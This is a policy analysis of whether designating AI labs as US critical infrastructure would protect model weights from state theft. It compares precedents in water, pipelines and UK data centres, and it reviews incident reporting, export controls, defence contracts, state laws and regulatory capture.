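The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried something similar for water, using an older and less suitable statute, the Safe Drinking Water Act, which Congress had written to keep contaminants out of the supply. A 2018 law added a requirement for systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to EPA that they had done so, but it set no minimum level of security. In March 2023 EPA sent the states a memorandum declaring that their periodic inspections of water systems had to cover cybersecurity, and presented this as an interpretation of existing rules.

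Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two water utility associations. They argued that EPA had created a new obligation without consulting the public or having authority from Congress. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

The following month, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, without interrupting the water supply. The government sent warnings to utilities and letters to state governors, and issued no new rule. The incident may have been too small to prompt Congress to act, but EPA also had no emergency power like TSA's. Agencies now have even less room to stretch old statutes, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

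An AI sector led by CISA would start closer to EPA's position than to TSA's. CISA has no general power to order a private company to secure its systems, and the one programme under which it inspected private plants has lapsed.

### British data centres

Britain recently tried the sequence that supporters of an AI sector have in mind on data centres, which AI depends on. On 12 September 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, classed them as critical national infrastructure, the British equivalent of a designated sector and the first addition since space and defence in 2015. The UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* lists what the status would bring: a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and help in coordinating the emergency services. The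 label covered cloud operators such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google as well as the buildings.

These benefits resemble those an American lab could expect from designation, and none of them binds anyone. CMS's *Data Centres officially designated as “Critical National Infrastructure”*, a law firm's note on the announcement, points out that the status would not immediately change legislation. Eighteen months later, UK ministers still conceded in *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, that there were "currently no minimum requirements" for data centres' cybersecurity or resilience.

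The requirements are to come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend security regulations dating from 2018. The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, and it had reached the House of Lords by June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the Lords are due to return to the bill on 7 December. More than two years after the designation, the bill is not yet law. Even after royal assent, ministers will have to bring the data centre provisions into force through secondary legislation, the detailed rules they make under an act.

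Once in force, the rules would apply to data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. SDxCentral's *UK's communications watchdog Ofcom could regulate data centers* gives a count of 224 British sites that rent space to customers, run by 68 operators. Each operator above the threshold would have to:

- register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, within three months
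- take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage security risks and limit the damage from incidents
- report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72
- tell customers whom the incident has probably harmed

Ofcom could enter premises, interview staff, order interim security measures and impose daily fines. The reporting duty also covers serious breaches that don't interrupt service, which matters for AI because a thief who copies model weights has no reason to interrupt it. However, as in the American proposal for a data centre sector, the duties would fall on the building's operator, not on a lab that rents space there. Sites that handle secret or top secret data for the government are exempt.

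The designation probably made it easier to include data centres in the cyber bill, which ministers intended to pass anyway. In a later policy statement, quoted by Computer Weekly, the government presented its commitment to "proportionate regulatory oversight" of data centres as following from the designation. But the previous government had already consulted on minimum requirements for data centres in December 2023, and the new one announced the bill in the summer of 2024, before Kyle designated data centres.

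Designating the buildings did not bring the models inside them under the rules. In a Lords debate in July 2026, members complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and detailed rules to follow. Smith's critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Ministers proposed the amendment without first designating AI labs.

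### First step and sufficient step

The table shows the number of years from the label to the first binding security standard. It leaves out rules that only require risk assessments, which water systems have had in some form since 2002.

| Industry | Label | Binding rule | Years between | What triggered the rule | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 1998 | 2008 | Almost 10 | 2003 blackout, then a new statute | Yes |
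| Chemical plants | 2003 | 2007 | Just over 3 | Fear of terrorism, then a new statute | Lapsed in 2023 |
| Pipelines | 1998 | 2021 | 23 | Colonial Pipeline attack, with a power from 2001 | Yes, by yearly renewal |
| Water systems | 1998 | 2023 | Almost 25 | EPA's new reading of an old statute | Withdrawn after seven months |
| British data centres | 2024 | None yet | More than 2 so far | Planned cyber bill | Not yet in force |

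The table gives only weak support to the "first step" claim. The label came first in every row, but presidents had labelled almost every major industry by the end of 2003, so nearly any later rule was bound to follow a label. Industries outside the table weaken the claim further. Federal regulators began imposing security rules on nuclear plants in the 1970s, decades before a president listed the plants as critical. The information technology industry, which arguably already includes AI labs, has had the label for more than 20 years and still has no general binding security standard.

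The label may still make it easier to adopt binding rules later. A lead agency and a council can write voluntary guidance, which officials can then make mandatory when Congress or a disaster gives them the chance. NERC had a voluntary cyber standard before Congress acted in 2005, and TSA had its pipeline guidelines. This advantage is smaller for AI, because Thiergart and colleagues have already drafted requirements for the highest security level without a designated AI sector.

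Waiting for a disaster to prompt rules is also a worse plan for AI than it was for electricity or fuel. Millions of people noticed the blackout, and drivers queued for petrol after the Colonial attack. Nobody outside the lab would notice the theft of a model's weights, and the lab itself might not, so the event for which a rule is most needed could happen without creating any pressure for one.

None of the precedents shows that designation alone is enough. Election systems were designated in 2017, and no binding federal cyber standard has followed. Even a binding rule may not protect against a state. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. Some energy and pipeline companies were subject to mandatory cyber rules by then, but the agencies did not publish a list of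 victims, so it is impossible to tell whether the hackers got into companies that complied.

Some members of Congress have tried to get around the statutory problem with rewards. PubKGroup's *Carrots and Sticks Proposed for “Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure”* describes a proposal to label the targets whose failure would do the most harm and offer their owners benefits, such as protection from lawsuits or priority for federal aid, for meeting security baselines. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress set up to rethink cyber defence, endorsed it. Industry and other interests opposed it, and it never became law. NSM-22 kept the idea of listing the most important organisations, but a president cannot grant protection from lawsuits by memorandum. A lab might well accept such a bargain, since it is already spending heavily on security and fears being sued over a breach.

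### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

A designation could most directly trigger a duty to report cyber incidents, because Congress has already passed the law that requires it. That law, CIRCIA, dates from 2022 and applies to certain organisations in the designated sectors, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* explains. If the president added an AI sector, its members could come under the reporting duty without another vote in Congress. But the act takes its definition of a sector from President Obama's 2013 directive, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that a sector added later doesn't count.

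The proposed rule would probably already cover the largest labs through the information technology sector, so designation would mostly remove doubt about their coverage. Designation would make more difference to smaller AI companies with valuable models, if CISA wrote criteria for the new sector that applied regardless of size. CISA would have to amend the rule to do that, and the current one has taken years.

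Congress also passed CIRCIA in response to disasters, in this case the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the Colonial Pipeline attack. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from Wiley Rein, gives the deadlines as March 2024 for a proposal and 18 months after its publication for a final rule. CISA published the proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, then moved its target to May 2026 and later to September. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the delay partly to scheduling problems during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Many commenters had also asked CISA to narrow the proposal and align it with other federal reporting rules.

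The final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until it takes effect, most private companies have no duty to report incidents to CISA. TSA's directives require pipeline operators to report, but a lab that reports a breach to CISA does so voluntarily.

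Under the proposed rule, a company would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, counted from when it reasonably believes one has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. If it didn't report, CISA could ask for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could go to court. A substantial loss of confidentiality would count as a serious incident, so the theft of model weights by hackers should qualify. Copying a model by querying it through ordinary customer accounts might not, because it involves no break-in.

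By the time a lab reports a theft, the thief already has the model. The reporting deadline starts only when the lab suspects something, and skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. CIRCIA does not require a lab to look harder for intruders, limit who can access the weights or restrict the data that leaves its network.

A report can still protect the next target. "One organization's detection is another's protection," Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said when the agency released a new reporting form in November. This should apply especially well to AI, because only a few companies hold models worth a state's effort, and an intelligence service that gets into one will probably try the same method on the others. CISA would need enough staff to recognise what a report meant and warn the other labs quickly. Reports would also give officials a record of attempted and successful thefts,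 which they now lack and which Congress could use to decide whether labs need a binding standard.

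## Protection without a new sector

Officials can bring a lab into the security system, or impose rules on it, without creating an AI sector. By December 2026 federal agencies, members of Congress and three states were pursuing several ways to do this. If one of these routes gave labs what a designation would, a new sector would be unnecessary. The table compares the routes on the points that matter most to a lab facing a nation-state attacker.

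| Route | Who acts | Legal power | Must labs comply? | Money for labs? | Directed at theft by states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on an ANCHOR-CI council | CISA's director | Power to set up advisory bodies | No | No | Only through shared warnings |
| "Crown jewels" approach | CISA | Its existing coordinating role | No | None announced | No, at disruption |
| AI information sharing centre | CISA and industry | None needed | No | None announced | Possibly |
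| June 2026 executive order | CISA, Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) | President's authority over agencies | No | No | No, at models' hacking abilities |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Export control law | Yes | No | Indirectly, at foreign access |
| Defence contracts | Pentagon | Procurement law and the contract | Yes, if they want the contract | Yes | In part |
| Secure AI Act | NSA | A bill Congress has not passed | Yes, if it passes | No | No |
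| State laws | California, New York, Illinois | State statutes | Yes | No | In part |

### Adding labs one at a time

The route that needs the least political effort is for CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors, as former DHS official Matt Hayden described to CyberScoop. The Federal Register notice that set up ANCHOR-CI seems to support a narrower version of this. Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the notice, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), describes an advisory body whose councils give "group advice and recommendations" to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Lead agencies can recommend members, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies explains, and CISA's director approves them and can appoint others.

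These are powers over council seats. None of the published accounts of the notice describes a power to change a company's legal status, give it services or impose duties on it. But a large lab arguably already belongs to the information technology sector, so a council seat may be most of what it lacks.

Labs could also get a council of their own. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, who used to run CISA's chemical security office, writes that cloud providers, data centre operators and "advanced technology firms" have never fit naturally into any of the 16 sectors. The new industry councils could give them a place. Members can include companies in emerging industries, according to *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* from AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry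 collaboration*, a former CISA employee suggests a cross-sector council on AI threats.

These councils would meet in private, but the same writer warns that their records would still be subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets, so a lab's account of a breach would probably stay confidential, though the lab's lawyers would have to trust officials to apply the exemption.

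CISA's turn towards "crown jewels" could in principle suit labs even better. Nick Andersen, the acting director, argued that concentrating on particular systems gives the agency an "attack surface that we can manage", according to GovCIO Media. A server holding the weights of a leading model is a small, well-defined target, and CISA could list it without deciding what belongs to an AI sector. But Andersen judges systems by how much harm their disruption would cause, and the examples in the article were grid connections, communications networks, transport systems and health databases. CISA would have to change that test to cover the theft of a model, which does not itself disrupt a system.

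### An information sharing centre for AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security, and in February 2026 Andersen was discussing plans to develop one, CyberScoop reported. The plan's centre would share information about AI-related threats with the existing critical infrastructure sectors, so it would mostly help organisations such as hospitals and power companies prepare for attacks that involve AI. A centre for protecting labs would need the labs' security chiefs as its core members and the theft of model weights as a main subject.

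Others have proposed related bodies, such as the AI threat fusion centre that Hersman (2026) argues for in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In the United States, a fusion centre is an office where agencies pool intelligence, which is closer to what labs lack. None of these bodies requires designating labs as critical infrastructure.

Any centre would depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies in any sector from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats under its rules. The act was close to expiring in November 2026, when a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage companies to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Renewing it would probably do more to help rival labs warn one another than creating a seventeenth sector.

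### What the space industry built without a designation

Space companies and universities founded their own information sharing centre in 2019, four years before the best-known proposal to make space a sector. Visner (2026), who chairs the centre's board, described it to the House subcommittee that was also considering data centres. The centre's members provide most of its funding. In 2023 it opened a watch centre in Colorado Springs that monitors threats to satellites, including hacking, jamming and bad space weather. The organisation has more than 120 members and formal agreements with several American agencies, NATO and authorities in eight other countries or territories. It once tracked a satellite that manoeuvred against commercial communications satellites and blocked their signals, and reported this to its members.

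Meanwhile the campaign for a designation failed. Montgomery says that CISA acknowledged in 2021 that space should be a sector, though Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes CISA as proposing only to evaluate the idea. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that carried on the work of the congressional commission, recommended the designation for four reasons:

- Adversaries had already attacked space systems and spied on them.
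- Other sectors depended on them.
- They had unusual physical and technical features.
- Much of the American equipment on the ground was abroad.

The first three reasons also apply to AI. But the commission acknowledged that the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already regulated parts of the space industry. President Biden did not make space a critical infrastructure sector in NSM-22 the following April.

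ARI attributes the decision mainly to the existing regulators, so it can argue that AI is different because it has no comparable regulator. Its point about unusual threats, such as stolen weights, addresses officials' objection that the bioeconomy's risks were too ordinary. It doesn't address their stated reason for refusing to make space a sector, which was that space was already part of many other sectors, as AI is.

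The space centre is a better model for labs than the elections centre, which closed after CISA stopped paying for it. A member-funded centre can survive a change of policy in Washington, and the leading labs could easily afford one. The evidence is limited, because Visner was describing an organisation he helps to run and did not say how many attacks it had prevented. He also said its members regard space systems as critical.

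The centre has not settled who in government is responsible for space. Montgomery told the same subcommittee that Congress should designate space as critical infrastructure, and said that CISA, NASA, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon each handle part of it. CISA sees only "a fraction of the picture" through its dealings with satellite communications companies. Montgomery wants NASA to become the lead agency, but he does not want the designation to bring new rules or give NASA power to regulate. Space companies would therefore gain a coordinator, and labs would gain little from copying the arrangement.

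### The June order and export controls

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 reaches labs directly by setting up voluntary classified testing. A lab can submit a model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the president rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center. The order has no provision for tests that are unfinished when the period ends. Since the arrangement is voluntary, the lab can apparently release the model anyway.

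Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the order's clearinghouse for software flaws followed in July. But a lab could pass the tests while a foreign intelligence service copied the tested model from its servers.

The Commerce Department showed within days that the government could also compel a lab. On 12 June its export control bureau directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. Anthropic had to withdraw the models until 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. According to the same analysis, the administration's measures together amounted to a licensing system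 in practice.

The Commerce Department did not need a new statute or a designated AI sector, and it acted before the classified tests could have begun. Its action weakens ARI's claim that no authority governs AI on a scale comparable to space, but the governance gap remains for theft. The directive stopped foreigners from using the models through Anthropic's own services. It did not require Anthropic to guard the weights any better, and a spy who steals weights bypasses export licensing. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so Commerce might be able to restrict which of a lab's employees handle weights. This would address one part of the insider problem, but it would place a heavy burden on labs that employ many foreign researchers.

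### Security terms in defence contracts

Of the existing routes, defence contracts come closest to an enforceable standard with money attached. Defence companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must already follow a federal list of security controls and report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. These rules protect the government's information, so they cover a lab's own model weights only if the contract or the Pentagon classes the weights as such information.

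Congress has started to close this gap. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 instructs the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, tampering and theft, and to write them into its procurement rules. If the Pentagon required enough security to resist a state attacker, labs that wanted its contracts would have to invest in protection that CISA's free services cannot supply, and could include the cost in their prices.

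A contract binds only a lab that agrees to it, and only while it lasts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 shows how quickly a lab's relationship with the government can break down. A lab might also build a secure copy of its system for the Pentagon while keeping the same weights on an ordinary network for its researchers. The contract would have to cover every copy to protect the model from a state that wants to steal it.

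### Senator Warner's bills

In July 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a more demanding version of the June order. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, its weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without the NSA's guidance, or about $36 million a year. The Attorney General would first have to give the company seven days to comply.

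Under the bill, the NSA could not block a release or order a fix, and its guidance would "inform voluntary vendor actions". The bill would therefore require labs to share their models but not to secure them. It would also create another copy of the weights. The NSA can probably defend its copy better than a lab can, but the transfer would need protection too. The bill also leaves much of the classified review undefined.

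Warner's companion bill on data centres could weaken security. It would require sites with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity and water use, and the government would publish the reports. Reports for new sites would include backup capacity and the fuel stored on site, from which an attacker could estimate how long the site could run without the grid. The bill would also cancel confidentiality terms that prevented these disclosures.

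King & Spalding thinks the bills are unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends. It notes that leading AI companies have proposed an industry body to set safety standards, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with industry. The body would resemble the one that writes the power grid's standards, and member fees could fund it so that it didn't depend on yearly budgets. To protect model weights, it would have to cover labs' security as well as their models' safety, and it would need a statute to bind a lab that refused to join.

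### State laws

Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required companies that develop the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow its own framework.

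SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A lab that published and followed a plan to stop criminals would comply even if a state could easily breach its defences. The law also requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, and a careful intelligence service would cause neither.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's model closely, including the published framework, but developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028, which neither of the other laws provides for. An auditor could discover that a lab had not built the defences it described, but auditing a company against its own framework would not strengthen a weak framework.

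In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the provisions these state laws share and then override the states. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress could override them before the federal replacement works, because many of the tests the replacement relies on don't exist yet. For model security, that would mean losing California's modest requirement and the Illinois audits with only a promise of federal protection in their place.

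### Who would be responsible

Supporters of a designation can reply that this activity shows why one is needed. CISA would seat labs on councils, the NSA would test their models, Commerce would decide who may use them and the Pentagon would write security terms for some of them, but none of these agencies is responsible for whether a lab can keep its weights secure. Montgomery makes the same argument about space. Critics say a space sector would be too complicated because the industry overlaps with so many others, and he replies that this overlap is why the government needs one.

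A lead agency would also have duties that Congress wrote into law in 2021, including helping companies identify threats, assess risks and respond to incidents. An executive order could assign similar tasks, but the next president could withdraw them more easily. These more durable duties are the clearest thing a designation would add to the other routes.

Supporters also say that later laws can build on a sector, as CIRCIA did when it based its reporting duty on the existing sectors. A sector is convenient for this but not necessary. Warner's bill defines the models it covers by what they can do, and California's law identifies companies by computing power and revenue. Either definition is a better basis for a rule about model weights than ARI's proposed sector, which also includes chip factories and power plants. In *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, which announces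 ARI's report, Justice says that voluntary corporate measures should not be AI's only protection, but a designation without a statute would mostly add voluntary government measures.

Hayden expects a turf war, like the earlier ones over who should lead on space, and this bears on the reply about responsibility. Commerce has already used its export powers, and the June order gives the Treasury a leading role, although the Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise for risks beyond banking. CISA, ARI's choice, seems the weakest of the three. Geller (2026) reported in October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the government's latest AI security project.

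A turf war between departments could delay a designation or produce a lead agency that the others ignore, but it need not stop the designation, because a president can overrule the departments. A lead agency also would not replace the others. Montgomery's own plan for space puts NASA in charge but leaves military systems to the Pentagon and satellite communications partly to CISA. An AI sector would likewise leave export controls with Commerce and military contracts with the Pentagon. The lead agency could therefore be blamed for a theft without controlling the strongest powers to prevent it.

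## Prestige, political goodwill and lighter regulation

A lab might want the designation even if it did nothing for its security. The president would have declared the lab's industry essential to the country. The lab's executives would sit on a council that advises the government, and its lobbyists could argue that any proposed rule would weaken an essential industry. Critics expect labs to gain these advantages whether or not their protection improves.

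Economists call the general problem regulatory capture. The classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, argues that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. A few companies stand to gain a great deal from such favours, so they organise and offer politicians votes and money in return. The cost is spread over millions of people, each of whom loses too little to bother finding out. As evidence, Stigler showed that in the early 1930s American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and to set lower weight limits where railways made short hauls and so faced more competition from trucks.

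Stigler wrote about agencies with power over their industries, and a lead agency for AI would at first have very little. An industry gains less by capturing an agency that can only advise. The danger of capture would grow if Congress later let the agency write binding rules, because its officials would by then have spent years as the labs' partners, in an office created because the industry was considered important.

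Designation would bring AI labs only modest prestige, because it already covers so much of the economy. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* points out that CISA's profile of the chemicals sector includes perfume and vehicle paint, and that the commercial facilities sector covers casinos and the film industry. By CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors account for more than half of the American economy. Labs arguably already belong to the information technology sector. Getting their own sector would be a rarer distinction, but few voters could name the existing 16.

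A council seat would also add little to the access labs have, because a company that can hire politically connected people does not need CISA's director to introduce it to officials. In 2026 OpenAI hired Senator Chuck Schumer's daughter away from Amazon, a move Gyauch-Lewis (2026) links to the AI industry's unusually great need for influence over government.

### Four shields and the law behind each

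The claim that designation would shield labs from regulation covers four separate protections, and they need very different things in law.

| Shield | What it needs in law | What the label would add |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from lawsuits | A statute | Nothing directly |
| Federal override of state rules | A statute, or an agency rule based on one | Nothing directly |
| Secrecy for information given to government | A statute, which Congress passed in 2002 | Near certainty that a lab's information qualifies |
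| Informal leniency | Nothing | A reason for officials to hold back |

A president cannot shield a company from lawsuits by designating it as critical infrastructure. Congress capped nuclear power plants' liability for accidents in 1957, four decades before the first presidential directive on critical infrastructure, and required the plants to carry insurance in return. AI developers would need a similar act of Congress. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published technical details of their models, whether or not they were designated as critical. The Defense Production Act does protect companies from liability for what they do to comply with a government order under the act, but that protection does not depend on belonging to a critical infrastructure sector.

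Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not displace state rules either. Federal law overrides state law, but a memorandum naming a sector only directs federal agencies. Even a federal regulatory programme may leave stricter state rules in place. After the Department of Homeland Security suggested in 2007 that its new rules for chemical plants could displace stricter state ones, Congress wrote into law that states could go further unless the two sets of rules actually conflicted. President Trump has not needed an AI sector to challenge state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and told agencies to use federal grants as leverage. The task force's lawyers could cite a designation in their briefs, but they would still need a federal law that the state law contradicted.

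The label would have its greatest legal effect on secrecy. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security. Officials may not release it under the Freedom of Information Act or state open-records laws, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith. The act relies on Congress's general definition of critical infrastructure rather than the list of sectors. A lab can therefore claim this protection today if it persuades the department that its systems are critical, and a designation would practically settle that question.

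A lab could use this protection to tell officials about a break-in without giving evidence to its rivals or to people suing it, or to keep an embarrassing failure from journalists. The act limits the second use, because it does not protect information that an agency compels a company to provide, and a court can still order the lab to produce its original records. Confidential discussion in sector councils is less secure, because it has depended on the Secretary of Homeland Security's decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write that confidentiality into law.

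Regulators can treat labs more leniently without any change in the law. Agencies choose which violations to pursue, and since a 1985 Supreme Court decision judges have generally not reviewed an agency's refusal to act. An official deciding whether to fine a lab might hesitate if the president had called its industry vital. Nobody would have to record that as the reason, so the effect would be hard to prove or rule out.

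### The essential-worker list of 2020

The closest evidence that companies can use the label to protect themselves from restrictions comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. CISA published its advisory list of essential critical infrastructure workers on 19 March 2020. The same day, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered Californians to stay at home except as needed to keep the federal critical infrastructure sectors running, which gave the federal categories legal force in the most populous state.

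Tesla made use of this in a dispute over its car factory in Fremont, California. Alameda County had stricter rules than the state and would not let the factory resume production. On 9 May Tesla sued the county, arguing that the federal list covered vehicle manufacturing and that the governor's order, which relied on that list, overrode the county's. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, restarted production two days later without permission, and President Trump called for the plant to open. The county then agreed to a safety plan and Tesla dropped the case. No judge ruled on Tesla's argument, so its defiance and the president's support may have helped it as much as the list did.

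Gun shops benefited from CISA's advisory list even where officials were free to ignore it. The first version did not mention them, but CISA added firearms manufacturers, retailers and shooting ranges on 28 March after gun industry groups lobbied for the change. Two days later the sheriff of Los Angeles County, who had been trying to close gun shops, let them reopen and cited the federal list. New Jersey's governor reversed the state's closure of gun shops the same day for the same reason.

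The meat industry, part of the food and agriculture sector, got more. On 28 April President Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act to keep meat plants open, although infections were spreading quickly among their workers. The Labor Department publicly offered informal leniency. It said that states and localities should not close plants that followed federal health guidance, and that it would consider supporting companies in court if workers sued them despite their good-faith efforts to follow that guidance.

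The courts were less accommodating. Relatives of workers who died after an outbreak at Tyson Foods' pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, sued the company in state court. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had kept working at the federal government's direction as part of the nation's critical infrastructure. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in December 2021, holding that the government does not turn a private company into its agent by calling its industry critical.

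The label therefore helped companies when a state had written it into its own orders or an official chose to defer to it, but not when a company asked a court to treat it as law. During the pandemic, officials had days to decide who could work, so they had good reason to want a ready-made list. A lab that opposed an ordinary safety bill would face legislators with more time and their own experts. CISA's list also covered data centre staff, under information technology, so an AI company could have benefited without a new sector.

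### The backstop dispute

Public money is the first favour on Stigler's list, and it caused a political row in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the company's data centre investments, meaning that taxpayers would cover some of the losses if those investments failed. She later said the word had "muddied the point". David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, distinguished help for the domestic supply chain from loan guarantees to OpenAI.

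On 18 November, Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, demanded an explanation from the White House. She wrote that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of the year, more than three times its revenue, and that it might be tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that the government would have to rescue it. She also accused the company of asking for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act to prop up its data centres.

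OpenAI's request was narrower than that. Lehane (2025), a letter from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer to the White House science office three weeks earlier, called for Congress to extend a tax credit for semiconductor factories to AI servers, AI data centres and parts for the electricity grid, which would have benefited OpenAI directly. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees, some under the Defense Production Act, for manufacturers of products such as copper and transformers. These would have helped OpenAI indirectly by easing shortages that were delaying its building plans. Warren's broader worry is still valid, because a company that plans to invest more than $400 billion in three years, as OpenAI did, can do great damage if it fails.

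None of this help required designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The tax credit needed an act of Congress, and the loans could have come from existing programmes. A designation might make the Defense Production Act easier to use, because the act counts protecting critical infrastructure as part of national defence. It would also give a struggling lab an official statement that its loss would be debilitating, which the lab could cite when asking for a rescue. The powers that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants for the sector's lead agency overlap heavily with OpenAI's requests.

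The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the government has already started bailing out AI firms through executive actions that support data centre construction. "Subsidy" is a more accurate term, because the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and the industry was expanding when it received this help.

### Local limits on data centres

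Developers could also use the label against towns that don't want data centres. President Trump took the developers' side in August 2026, and Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) quotes his economic case, a promise of "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place" for communities that accept them. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of computing a national security priority, which gives developers a security argument they could cite at planning hearings.

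Designation would have no legal effect on local land-use limits. Local governments get their power over land use from the states, and a presidential memorandum cannot take it away. Governments that wanted to override local limits have used other means. A 2025 West Virginia law bars counties and towns from applying their zoning rules to certain large data centres. A July 2025 order from President Trump sped up federal permits and opened federal land to data centres. British ministers proposed in July 2024 that planning policy should make room for data centres, two months before they classed them as critical national infrastructure. There is no clear known case of an American developer using data centres' existing critical status to defeat a local limit. However, gun shops won their exemptions without a court ruling, and a planning board that feared a lawsuit might give way as the sheriff did.

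### Who is asking

*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) presents the designation as a lobbying campaign in which "AI industry groups" have spent months seeking surveillance of their critics and more funding. The main document it describes is ARI's report, but ARI campaigns for AI regulation, and the report asks for duties that a trade association would normally resist.

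ARI is connected to one lab, Anthropic. ARI's president, the former congressman Brad Carson, also helps to lead Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and to which Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026. The proposal therefore suits at least one lab's political strategy, but this link doesn't make ARI a voice for the industry. Other AI companies and investors have funded a rival political network that opposes most state AI laws.

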